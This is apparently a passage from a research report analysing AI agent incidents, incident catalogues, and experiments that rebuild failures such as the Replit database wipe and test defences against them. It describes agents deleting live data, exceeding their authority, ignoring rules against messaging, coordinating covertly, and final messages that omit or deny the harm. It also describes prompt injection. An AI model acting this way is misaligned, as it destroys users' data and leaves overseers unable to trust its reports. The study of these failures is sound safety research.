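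The true figure for precondition checks is probably below the limit. Zhang, Zhang and Tan traced only 17 of their 409 bugs (4%) to a missing check, such as code that used a value without testing whether it existed. Many of these checks also test the program's own data rather than the agent's decisions, such as a check that a document has loaded before the program searches it. Probably only a small share of ordinary fixes therefore add verification in this report's sense.

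This isn't a criticism of the developers, because when a library has removed a setting, the right repair is to stop sending it, and an extra check would only report the problem. The low share of prompt changes also makes sense, since most of these faults are in code. The exceptions can be hard to recognise. One programmer on Stack Overflow had an agent that could not answer "What's my name?" from the conversation but could answer "Do you know my name?". This looked like a memory fault, but the cause was how the model interpreted the two questions.

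Zhang, Zhang and Tan found that 44% of the fixes also added a test to the framework's code. The share was 66% for code that coordinates agents and 47% for the Intelligence layer, which had the most bugs. They see this as a gap in testing and attribute it partly to the lack of good ways to simulate a model's behaviour. A test for the Qwen3 bug, however, needs only the two saved pieces of the call. This report doesn't count any of these tests as verification, just as it doesn't count Anthropic's release tests.

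A repair in one framework may leave the same fault in another. Zhang, Zhang and Tan looked for counterparts to 35 bugs in other frameworks and found them for 16, though many of the 35 were chosen because they involved features that the frameworks share. For example, AutoGen's saved logs had been missing data. The researchers checked LangChain for a similar bug and found that LangChain lost the details of tool calls when it saved a conversation. LangChain's maintainers acknowledged the problem but, instead of fixing it, suggested moving to a newer memory feature in LangGraph.

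Agents can do some of this maintenance themselves. Islam, Raza and Wardat built a system in which one agent proposes a fix and another reviews it. With Gemini 3 Pro, it repaired 22 of 37 small programs that ran without an error message but gave wrong results, compared with 19 without the reviewer. The test set was small, and Google has since replaced the model. The reviewer read the code and searched the web but did not run the repaired programs.

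### When exception handling hides a fault

In Python, a failed operation raises an exception, which stops the program unless some code catches it. Catching exceptions is often right, because one failed tool should not end a long task. Shah and colleagues found that two thirds of faults in exception handling showed up as uncaught exceptions.

But a handler can also turn a visible failure into a silent one. Suppose an agent has a tool for deleting old projects, and the tool has crashed because the database connection dropped. A developer stops the crashes like this (the code is invented):

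```python
def delete_project(name):
    try:
        database.drop(name)
    except Exception:
        pass
    return f"Deleted {name}"
```

The next time the connection drops, `database.drop` raises an exception as before. The handler catches it, but `pass` does nothing, so Python continues to the last line and returns "Deleted" with the project's name. The harness gives this result to the model, which tells the user that the project is gone. The repair looks successful because the crashes have stopped, but the fault has moved to the end of the wide boundary, and the tool now reports a deletion that never happened.

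Shah and colleagues describe a real case in which MindsDB, software that connects AI models to databases, failed to report errors from a deletion. The scripts in Wu's assistant likewise discarded errors from failed notifications.

A better repair reports the failure and then looks at the result:

```python
def delete_project(name):
    try:
        database.drop(name)
    except ConnectionError as error:
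        return f"Could not confirm deletion of {name}: {error}"
    if database.exists(name):
        return f"{name} still exists"
    return f"Deleted {name}"
```

The handler now passes the error on, so the model can try again or tell the user. This is useful, but it tests nothing. The `if` line checks the outcome by querying the database to see whether the project is still there. The wording "could not confirm" matters because the connection may have dropped after the database carried out the command.

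Neither version would stop an agent from deleting the wrong project. To prevent that, the developer would need to add a check before `database.drop`, such as one that refuses to delete any project with active users. The better version catches only connection errors, so any other unexpected error will still stop the tool. This inconveniences the user but gives the developer an error message to start from.

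## What two incident catalogues can and cannot count

Most bugs in agent frameworks only waste a programmer's time. Incident catalogues collect events, across many products, that did harm or could have. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a public list of 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Wang and colleagues compiled another catalogue from 253 reports for ROGUE-AI, the replication study that rebuilt the Replit deletion. Both are useful, but neither can show how often agents cause damage or how often safeguards fail, and the registry has very little information about safeguards.

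### What the registry admits

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487. They admitted a record only if they could retrieve at least one web page and quote a passage from it verbatim that establishes the event. They set aside 52 leads without such a page. The rule keeps out rumours, but they acknowledge that a quotation proves only that a source made a claim. The newspaper story about the deleted Swedish television season could have met the rule, though probably with the lower of the registry's two confidence ratings.

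The AI itself acted in 380 of the registry's records. In most of the others, it was the target of an attack or a person acted on its output. Of the 380, 44 concern vehicles and other physical machines that don't use generative AI, so Kumar and colleagues base their main results on the remaining 336, in which a generative system acted.

They also separate realized harm, which a real party suffered, from demonstrated attacks. The Replit deletion is listed as realized, and the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer. This distinction is the registry's most useful feature, since counting the two together would overstate the harm.

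### Where the 24% comes from

Of the 336 records, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. The breakdown by how each event came to light suggests that this share depends partly on how events were discovered, so it may not reflect how often agent failures cause harm.

| How the event came to light | Realized harm, main 336 records | Realized harm, all 487 records |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody observed an attack or attempted attack in real use | 44 of 56 | 92 of 110 |
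| An agent or other system failed without an attacker | 34 of 38 | 87 of 92 |
| Somebody found a flaw in a product and disclosed it responsibly | 2 of 164 | 2 of 199 |
| Researchers staged a demonstration | 1 of 78 | 3 of 86 |
| Total | 81 of 336 (24%) | 184 of 487 (38%) |

Flaws that researchers report before anyone exploits them have usually harmed nobody, whereas failures without an attacker usually become public because somebody lost something. The 24% therefore mainly reflects how many records of each type the registry contains. If researchers had published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would have fallen to 19% without any agent becoming safer.

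One prolific publisher can also change the share of records that involve realized harm. An independent security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Without that site the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%. Kumar and colleagues are right not to offer either number as a correction, because removing the largest sources doesn't make the remaining ones representative.

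The same problem affects comparisons of harm by level of autonomy, which people might use to argue for approval steps. Realized harm occurred in 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for agents that needed approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But 33 of the 59 fully autonomous records came from observed attacks or failures without an attacker, compared with 7 of the 83 assistant records. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full catalogue to give each group the same mix of disclosure types, the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no clear trend. Autonomy may still make harm more likely, but these records aren't enough to establish that. Only a handful of them involve approval steps outside research and disclosure.

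### Missing information about controls

For 390 of the 487 records (80%), the sources don't show whether a control worked. The other 97 are unlikely to be typical, because people seldom report a control that worked. Kumar and colleagues code the missing outcomes as unknown and leave control outcomes out of their statistics. Treating those unknowns as "no control" would produce an unsupported finding about unprotected agents.

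According to its website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) records "whether a safeguard existed and held", but that field is mostly empty. The registry is also supposed to cover what an agent could touch, but tool access is "unknown" in all 487 records. Poor sources may not be the only reason, because public accounts of the Replit deletion, which is in the registry, explain that a development session could reach live data. The registry also has a field for repairs, but Kumar and colleagues don't break them down, so we can't tell how many added verification.

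The people who built the registry work for Anaconda, a software company, and have a commercial interest in the registry's subject. Anaconda (2026) announced on 4 August that it had bought Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda acquires Enkrypt AI to expand AI security and governance platform* identifies Sahil Agarwal, one of the paper's five authors, as Enkrypt AI's co-founder and chief executive. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products and that this creates a conflict of interest in what they collect and how they code it. They planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it wasn't running when they froze the data.

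A security company benefits from a long list of alarming events, but Kumar and colleagues repeatedly warn against using the list to estimate risk or rank vendors, which goes against that commercial interest. I would worry more about the labels. One curator assigned or settled them, and a second person reviewed all 487 records with the existing labels in view. That review can catch mistakes, but it doesn't show whether two people working separately would agree.

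### The ROGUE-AI catalogue

Wang and colleagues used AI agents to search the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Another agent then compared each of the 253 records with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's post-mortem, a security advisory or the victim's own account. It confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually by changing a number, a date or a model's name. Two records, including the Swedish one, conflicted with their sources, and 7 remained unconfirmed.

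30% of the records needed a correction. Some of the mistakes may have come from the searching agents rather than the press, but coding an incident from the first story found is risky either way. Only 29 of the incidents in the final pool rely on news alone.

That pool contains 199 incidents. Wang and colleagues kept a verified incident if an action the agent chose caused the harm and if they could reproduce it without training a model. They excluded failures of a company's own infrastructure and incidents in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted.

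| Type of evidence | Incidents | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the wild | 72 | None in 62 |
| Attacks that researchers demonstrated on a shipped product | 89 | Present in 88 |
| Companies' own evaluations | 28 | No separate count |
| Attack campaigns described in threat reports | 10 | All, by definition |

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks but only 2 of the 72 cases of harm in the wild. In those 72 cases, the most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21), meaning a high-impact action without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require. In 10 cases the agent exceeded its goals, and in 7 it broke an explicit instruction. The most common harm was data loss (32 cases).

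These figures fit the cases above, most of which involved no attacker. In the registry, however, only 34 of 81 cases of realized harm (42%) were failures without an attacker, compared with 62 of 72 (86%) in ROGUE-AI. Part of the gap probably arises because the registry can include criminals who misuse an agent, whereas ROGUE-AI excludes malicious owners and groups attack campaigns separately. The registry also starts three years earlier. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of the share of real-world harm that happens without an attacker.

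Both catalogues may also undercount attacks, whatever their inclusion rules, because victims may never notice some of them. Crane noticed within minutes that his database was gone, but a company may never find out that its agent forwarded a confidential document to an attacker.

### How far to trust the cause labels

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled each incident separately from its catalogue record. GPT-5.6-luna settled their disagreements, which affected 134 incidents. Agreement between the first two models ranged from a kappa of 0.88 for the type of attacker to 0.65 for whether an agent's decision had caused the harm. The weaker agreement on the causal label is unfortunate because that label helps determine whether an incident enters the pool.

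One of the researchers read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with every label for attacker and cause. GPT-5.6-luna relabelled the 72 cases of harm in the wild without seeing the earlier labels, and matched them on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases and on the cause in 55. This test was not fully independent, because the same model had settled the original disagreements. With 17 of the 72 causes in dispute, the difference between 23 cases of wrong targets and 21 of unchecked authority is too small to show which cause was more common.

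The labelling rules affect these two counts even more. Each incident gets one cause, and if several fit, the labellers choose the one closest to the agent's decision. They use "unchecked authority" only when no other cause applies. The PocketOS agent deleted the wrong volume with a token that could do far more than its task required, so the case would count as a wrong target and the totals would omit the token's excessive permissions. The 21 incidents labelled "unchecked authority" are therefore a minimum for those involving excessive authority. It may also have contributed to many of the 23 wrong targets, so a company that used these counts to choose between better targeting and narrower permissions would underrate the value of narrowing permissions.

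### A boundary that the definition sets

For Wang and colleagues, an event is an incident only if an agent built on an LLM used a tool in a way that did harm or gave an attacker what they wanted. Nearly every such event lies within the wide boundary, so a finding that almost all 199 incidents arose there would follow from the inclusion rule and would not be a discovery about agents.

The rule also excludes most failures at the narrow boundary. When CrewAI crashed because a call lacked a coworker's name, the agent took no harmful action, so there was no incident to record. When the shell removed words from a commit message in Gemini-CLI, the agent had not chosen the altered message. Even if such a bug had deleted a folder, the labellers might well have filed it as a flaw in the vendor's platform, one of the two causes that the pool leaves out. None of the nine remaining causes covers a harness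 that misreads a call.

The study of four issue trackers had the opposite bias because its researchers selected bugs that involved the harness. The two results therefore don't contradict each other.

Publication habits also distort comparisons between companies. Wang and colleagues count 53 incidents involving Anthropic's products, 50 for OpenAI's and 22 for Google's, but the first two totals include incidents the companies found in their own tests. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, 21 come from Anthropic's own reports on its models. A company that published nothing would have a much lower count. METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

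The growth in incidents over time is just as hard to interpret. Among incidents with no attacker, the ROGUE-AI pool has 13 from 2025 and 77 from the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, but people also use them more, and journalists now know to look for such stories.

### Two imaginary agents

A catalogue can mislead if it has no denominator, meaning the number of tasks in which a failure could have occurred. Suppose that coding agents A and B are equally error-prone, and each tries to delete the wrong files in one task out of 1,000. A's harness requires the user to confirm every deletion, and users reject 90% of the wrong ones. B's harness has no such check. If A has many more users, and they are more likely to make a failure public, a catalogue could list more incidents for A even though B deletes the wrong files ten times as often per task.

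| | Agent A, with confirmation | Agent B, without |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in a month | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong deletions attempted | 1,000 | 20 |
| Stopped by the user | 900 | 0 |
| Completed | 100 | 20 |
| Reported in public | 50 | 2 |
| Actual rate of harm | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 1,000 tasks |

A curator who found every public report would have 52 records, 50 of them about A. By that count A looks 25 times as dangerous as B, although B does harm ten times as often per task. The confirmation step also looks useless, because it was present in 50 of the 52 cases and failed each time. The records leave out the 900 deletions it stopped, because nobody publishes a report when a user clicks "No".

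If the companies published the number of tasks, the curator could correct for A's popularity, but not for its users being more likely to report failures. The curator would need records of near misses to judge the confirmation step. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) observes that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but that no widely adopted system does so for AI. Only 5 of the registry's 92 failures without an attacker ended without harm, surely because people rarely report near misses.

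Companies' own monitoring would fill only part of the gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents.

Some uses of a catalogue, such as finding gaps in a benchmark, don't need a denominator. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases that tests whether agents obey instructions an attacker has planted in a tool's output. Every case involves an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still wipe a live database while fixing a bug. One well-documented deletion is enough to justify a test for that, however rare such deletions are.

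### What reports should contain

Many of the gaps come from the original reports. Ezell and colleagues propose what a report should contain and what information developers should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted log, or the parts that aren't sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and the harness, with times and identifiers |
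| The system | The exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and harmless settings | Training details, evaluations, safeguards, and a log of changes to each version |
| Tools | Each tool's version, what it can do, and what access it requires | The calls the agent made, how it got access, the tool's state before and after, and any errors |

Wang and colleagues found that public reports seldom include the model and its version, the system prompt, the harness, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful action. Grigorev's post-mortem is one of the better ones because it includes the command, the permission mode and a list of repairs. Crane named the model and reproduced the exact request but left out his approval settings. Amazon's reply about Kiro includes almost none of the information in the table.

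In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to extend the list for security incidents. They add what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, whose identity it used for each call, and who had delegated the task. They also distinguish the autonomy a product's design allows from the autonomy the agent had during the incident, and the tools available to it from those it used. These additions would have helped with several cases above. A record of the agent's actual autonomy would show that Grigorev had switched off permission requests, and a record of identity might settle whether a person or an agent deleted the Swedish episodes.

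Neither proposal lists the repair among the things a report should contain. An investigator could reconstruct it from the change logs that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep, but a reader of the public report could not. This is the most serious omission for anyone who wants to know whether repairs add verification. Two sentences in the report would be enough to state what changed and whether the change can stop or flag an action.

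More detailed reports can expose personal data and trade secrets contained in logs. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might cause an incident to force a company to disclose confidential information. They suggest that standard reports use broad categories instead of narrative text. This would protect privacy but remove the detail that makes an account like Grigorev's useful. For example, a category such as "backup failure" would not show that the deletion request had also covered the backups.

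Laws require little of this so far. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list these as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Losing a course platform's homework would probably not qualify. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the reporting duty began to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. The Act also requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but it does not specify fields for tool calls or delegation.

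An industry group has proposed a voluntary scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes it as a draft scheme for confidentially reporting security incidents and near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials, file a first report within four business days, and publish a preliminary account within 30 days "when appropriate". They would also provide an update on repairs within 90 days; the other two proposals include no such update. The draft offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details.

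SAFE would cover the laboratories' hacking incidents better than most of the other cases. The reportable events that Axios lists are unauthorised access to another party's system, breaches of confidential information, and continued probing after the operator suspects a problem. The list doesn't include an agent deleting its own user's database, although data loss was the most common harm among real-world incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue. SAFE is modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. Kumar and colleagues point out that, according to NASA, those reports can't show how often events occur, so even a successful SAFE would not supply the denominators needed to calculate incident rates.

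## Rebuilding reported incidents to test their stated causes

A catalogue entry can record a report's claim that a shared database led to a deletion by an agent, but it can't test that claim. Wang and colleagues used their ROGUE-AI catalogue as the starting point for experiments that test such claims. They rebuilt 96 of its incidents offline, some more than once, with and without the feature given as the cause in the report, and ran current models on both versions.

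### A report as a causal claim

Wang and colleagues divide each report into five parts: the agent's task, the environment, a hazard in that environment, the action the agent took, and the harm that followed. If the report is right to blame the hazard, agents should cause the harm more often when the hazard is present. For a given model, the size of that effect is

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

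Here h is the harm, H is the hazard and ¬H is its absence. The "do" means that the researchers add or remove the hazard themselves. Comparing companies that share a database between testing and production with companies that don't might not isolate the hazard's effect, because the first group might also be careless in other ways.

They estimate each probability as the share of test sessions that end in harm. The version without the hazard, called the matched control, keeps whatever made the harmful action attractive. For example, if the hazard is a test suite connected to the live database, the control still has a test suite worth running.

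A program checks whether harm occurred by inspecting the final state, such as database rows, files, payments and sent mail. It ignores what the agent says, which can be misleading. In 77 of the 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm.

AI agents did most of the building, at an average of $3.28 per rebuild, and a model from a different company reviewed each rebuild. Where a report left out details, the builders used neutral defaults. They could not add rules, pressure or hints, or give a tool a name like `delete_prod_db` that would reveal the test. Each rebuild also had to let a reckless script cause the harm in the incident version but not in the control.

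### The Replit rebuild

The Replit rebuild is a demo application in a sealed container. The system prompt imposes a code freeze, and the user reports that the application's search for executives is broken. According to the project's README file, preview, testing and production share one database. The test suite recreates the executives table in that database each time it starts, so an agent that fixes the search and runs `make test` to check its work wipes 1,206 live records. In the matched control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database.

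Across the five models tested, agents wiped the live rows in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. The shared database therefore raised the rate of harm by an estimated 50 percentage points.

The models differ widely around that average. GPT-5.6-luna, one of two OpenAI models in the study, wiped nothing in 60 repeated incident sessions or 30 repeated control sessions, so its estimated effect is zero, though its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 6%. In a comparison with shipped products, the other OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-sol, kept the rows in all three sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept them in two of three. Most of the harm therefore probably came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

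The control is also a small version of the repair that Replit adopted, so the experiment supports separating the databases. It also suggests a more cautious model would help. When Wang and colleagues ran the rebuild in Codex and Claude Code, both agents asked for permission because of the freeze, and neither deleted the rows.

The experiment shows that a shared database is dangerous with some current models, but it does not establish how Lemkin's Replit agent lost his records. The commands the agent ran are not public, so the builders had to supply a mechanism, and they chose a test command that deletes data as a side effect. Lemkin's agent may instead have deleted the data intentionally.

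### How often the harm came back

Each of the five models ran three times in every version of each of the 108 rebuilds. Depending on the model, agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions, which included the hazard, and in at most 1% of control sessions, which did not. GPT-5.6-luna caused the harm in 64 of 357 incident sessions and 1 of 549 control sessions.

The low rate of harm in the controls is weak evidence that the agents were careful, because the builders had designed and tested the controls so that even a reckless agent would do no harm. The rate in the incident sessions is more informative, because nothing forced the agents into the hazard and they still caused the harm in roughly a fifth to a third of sessions.

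Differences between rebuilds explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 rebuilds, and none did in 51. The choice of model may still matter, since all five ran in the same simple harness and their harm rates differed sharply in the Replit rebuild. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of incident sessions on the 63 rebuilds where the researchers could test it, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five.

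Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the rebuilds. That figure includes results from two further rounds of work on the 51 rebuilds in which the five models had not reproduced it.

| Stage | Rebuilds reproduced | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The five models, in the main runs | 57 | 53% |
| Older or weaker models, with the rebuild unchanged | 23 | 74% |
| Revised rebuilds | 16 | 89% |

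The revisions gave agents more turns, restored details of the product or removed things that the report didn't contain. In several attacks, for instance, the way the product displayed images had helped data leak, and the original reports left this out. The matched controls received the same changes.

The 89% reproduction rate doesn't establish that 89% of the reports are correct about the cause. A single harmful session counted as a reproduction, and the researchers kept revising each rebuild until a model caused the harm or they ran out of changes that the report allowed. Only 32 of the 108 rebuilds showed a statistically significant difference between incident and control in the main runs. In the 23 rebuilds that needed older or weaker models, the five main models didn't repeat the original mistake. One of these was based on an incident in which a cryptocurrency agent mistakenly transferred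 $441,000, and reproducing it required Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model.

### The twelve that failed

In 12 of the rebuilds, no model reproduced the failure. Seven of these involve destructive commands or cloud systems, including versions of the Kiro outage and Grigorev's Terraform deletion. According to Wang and colleagues, the reports describe the harmful command but little of the conversation and tool output before it.

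The context before each deletion may have been decisive. Grigorev's agent had unpacked the old state file itself, and it turned to `terraform destroy` after failing to remove the duplicates one at a time. For Kiro, the public record doesn't include the engineer's request. The builders had to guess the context, so their failure to reproduce the Kiro deletion gives Amazon's version no real support.

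Three more failed rebuilds concern tests at AI laboratories in which an agent left its permitted environment. The rebuilt task gave the agent no reason to leave, and no model did. The other two involve prompt injections, one of them the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the injected requests as attacks and refused them.

### One step of the Hugging Face incident

Wang and colleagues rebuilt only the first step of the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents that were supposed to work alone began to use a shared message board. The full incident was too large to rebuild and depended on flaws in OpenAI's own infrastructure.

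Seventy copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 ran in separate containers. Half could not finish their task because they lacked a decryption key, which, according to a note, had gone to another agent by mistake. One line in the agents' configuration listed a message board, and no rule forbade using it. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted a request for it, the first after 62 seconds, and all 35 read other agents' posts. When the line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

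In another version, the prompt forbade agents from messaging other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. The prompt also included a sentence about scoring that the original reports lack, so it isn't clear how much the rule reduced posting.

Wang and colleagues conclude that one configuration line was enough for agents to start coordinating. That is generous, because no agent that held a key opened the board, so nobody answered the requests. The original agents cooperated far more. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 joined the board within a few hours and exchanged over a thousand messages. They also had to create the board themselves, which one agent did by making folders in the package service's cache after agents had noticed traces of one another there. The agents in the rebuild were given a ready-made board, so the experiment tests only whether agents will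 use an available channel, not whether they will invent one.

### Warnings, rules and safe paths

To find out why agents caused harm, Wang and colleagues changed one element of a rebuild at a time and reran whole sessions. For each model, they used the 7 to 11 rebuilds it had failed most consistently. The percentages below are therefore much higher than the 18% to 33% in the main runs and are useful only compared with one another.

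| Change | Sessions with harm, range over the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| A note that states the hazard but not its consequence | 58–82% |
| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2% (1 of 40) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |
| The rule restated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A safe way to do the task, not mentioned in the request | 67–100% |
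| The same safe way, named in the request | 17–60% |

The neutral note was as long as the full warning but unrelated to the hazard. It barely changed the results, so the warning must have worked through its content and not just by interrupting the agent. In the Replit rebuild, the full warning said that the tests drop the production database. A safe path would be a second test command that uses a temporary database. Agents rarely looked for such a path but often took it when the user mentioned it.

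Restating a rule did much less than the full warning. This recalls Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters, but the experiment suggests an explanation other than disobedience. An agent told not to change production data can run the tests in good faith if it doesn't realise that they do so. The transcripts fit this explanation. GPT-5.6-sol, as judge, read 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and found none in which the agent had named the hazard before acting. In 64 of those sessions, an earlier tool output had shown the hazard.

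Rules can work better when they say what the user has authorised. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of some passwords. Claude Code exceeded its authorisation in 17.1% of sessions when the prompt didn't spell out what it could touch, and in none when it did. In the folder example, an agent can check a file name against the permitted list, but it can't tell from a code freeze what a test command will do to a database.

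The full warning is impressive as an experiment but hard to use as a fix. Someone has to know about the hazard to write the warning, and a developer who knows that the tests drop the live database would do better to give the tests a separate database. A program that can detect that the tests are connected to the live database can also refuse to run them. This report classifies the warning as steering because the command still runs if the model ignores it.

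### Causes at the harmful step

Wang and colleagues also tested individual decisions by cutting 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step and having the same model choose the next step five times. They then repeated this with one edit at a time, such as removing the user's request for the harmful step or adding a warning to the last tool output.

An edit counted as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm, by a margin unlikely to be chance, and a neutral note in the same place did not. With five repeats, this test is so strict that a drop from five harmful choices to one would not pass. At least one edit passed in 118 sessions, and more than one passed in 62 of these, so the categories in the first seven rows below can overlap.

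| Cause | Sessions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The task asked for the step | 63 | Removing the request, or the pressure in it, reduced harm |
| The agent never saw the hazard | 53 | A warning reduced harm whether it came early or late |
| The rule needed to come from the user | 32 | Repeating it in the user's message reduced harm |
| The agent followed a third party's text, with no attacker | 21 | Removing the text reduced harm |
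| A late warning was not enough | 19 | Only an early warning reduced harm |
| The agent followed an attacker's text | 13 | Removing the text reduced harm |
| An early warning was not enough | 6 | Only a warning just before the step reduced harm |
| The agent saw the hazard and acted anyway | 42 | The model repeated the harm at least four times in five, and no edit helped |
| A rare slip | 14 | The model seldom repeated the harm |

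That leaves 34 sessions without an identified cause.

The two largest categories need different fixes. If the agent didn't know that a folder held the only copy of a file, better information might be enough. If the user asked for the harmful step, as Grigorev did when he approved `terraform destroy`, the obvious safeguard is one that doesn't depend on the user's request, such as deletion protection.

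Better information would probably not help in the 42 sessions where the agent identified the hazard and acted anyway. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounts for 22 of them and Gemini 3.5 Flash for 15. Steering is a weak safeguard, particularly for these two models, and something outside the model has to stop the action.

### The defence trials

Wang and colleagues tested defences in about half of the rebuilds, mostly defences that the incident report had described or the vendor later adopted. The figures below combine results from all five models.

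| Defence | Examples | Kind of fix | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels | A rule in the system prompt, marks around untrusted text, a model that monitors actions | Mostly steering | 26 of 198 (13%) |
| Tool-layer checks | Lists of permitted actions, spending caps, narrower credentials | Verification (precondition check) or restriction | 26 of 730 (4%) |
| Approval by a simulated user | The harness holds an action until the user agrees | Verification (approval) | 0 of 135 |
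| Data-flow tracking | Software tracks where data came from and limits what the agent may do with it | Verification (precondition check) | 0 of 141 |

All the approaches left fairly little harm, but the table can't be used to rank them, because each kind of defence ran on different rebuilds and some rebuilds cause harm far more readily than others. The approval trials covered 27 sessions per model, or about nine rebuilds at three sessions each, while the tool-layer checks covered several times as many. The second row mixes verification with restriction, so the trials can't show which works better.

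One rebuild gives a cleaner comparison because only the check changed. A user approves an outside tool, and its supplier later changes what the tool does. When the harness stored the approval under the tool's name, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions. When it compared a fingerprint of the tool's description at every call, harm occurred in none of 16. Both versions have an approval step, but only the second checks whether the tool has changed since the user approved it.

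Checks that looked only at the form of an action were weaker when the researchers rephrased the attacks.

The perfect score for approval depends on the simulated user, who, unlike Grigorev, never approves more than the task requires. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites research that compared simulated customers with real ones in tests of shopping assistants. Agents' success rates differed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer, and the errors were systematic. There is no comparable test of simulated approvers, but real people would surely approve some of the harmful actions.

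Approval can also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna finished the user's task in 7 of 27 sessions with approval (26%), compared with 94 of 234 without any defence (40%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent was left waiting for an answer or that the user refused a step the task needed. The other four models finished a larger share of tasks with approval than without, but their sessions with and without approval also came from different rebuilds. Data-flow tracking seems less disruptive for GPT-5.6-luna, which finished 18 of 27 tasks with it.

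### How far the rebuilds can be trusted

Wang and colleagues checked their method by having GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents from the catalogue records without seeing the existing rebuilds. Rates of harm were very similar, at 11 of 30 sessions for the new versions and 11 of 33 for the old. The most worrying result for the method is that the two versions agreed on whether an incident reproduced in only 6 of the 11 cases, little better than a coin toss. Some of the disagreement is due to chance, since each version had only about three incident sessions. Even so, the results are more reliable as a general picture of how agents fail than as a judgment on any one report.

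Some of the controls are also flawed. In 5 of the 32 rebuilds with the strongest evidence, every control changes something besides the hazard, so that other change may have contributed to the difference in results. In two others, a malicious mail server copies every message the agent sends, so any email counts as harm and the result is weak evidence of the agent's judgement.

Agents had at most 10 to 26 turns, depending on the kind of rebuild, whereas Lemkin had worked with his agent for over 100 hours. The short sessions may matter most for failures that build up over a long conversation. In the rebuild of Yue's inbox, GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 30 sessions, but the compaction experiment described earlier, which used a different model and a very long conversation, produced deletions.

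Models may also behave differently if they suspect a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated security exercises at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of its runs, while most other models did so in fewer than 10%. Wang and colleagues checked whether models recognised the famous incidents behind the rebuilds. Three models, shown the opening of each rebuild, identified the right incident for only 12 of the 108, and those 12 reproduced about as often as the rest.

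Evidence from real products comes only from ten rebuilt incidents involving destructive actions. Wang and colleagues ran each one three times in Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and three times in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with approval prompts off. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all from the same rebuilt incident. In it, a user's files are stored in iCloud and the computer holds only empty placeholders, which the agent copies to a new folder before deleting the originals. In the researchers' own harness, the same two models caused harm in 3 and 4 of 30 sessions.

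The similar totals are weak evidence that the two products behave alike, because nine of the ten rebuilds caused no harm in either. In a much bigger test, Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped its authority in 1.1% to 27.7% of sessions, depending on the product it ran in. The lowest rates were in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. The 18% to 33% from a single research harness could therefore be well above or below the rate in any particular product.

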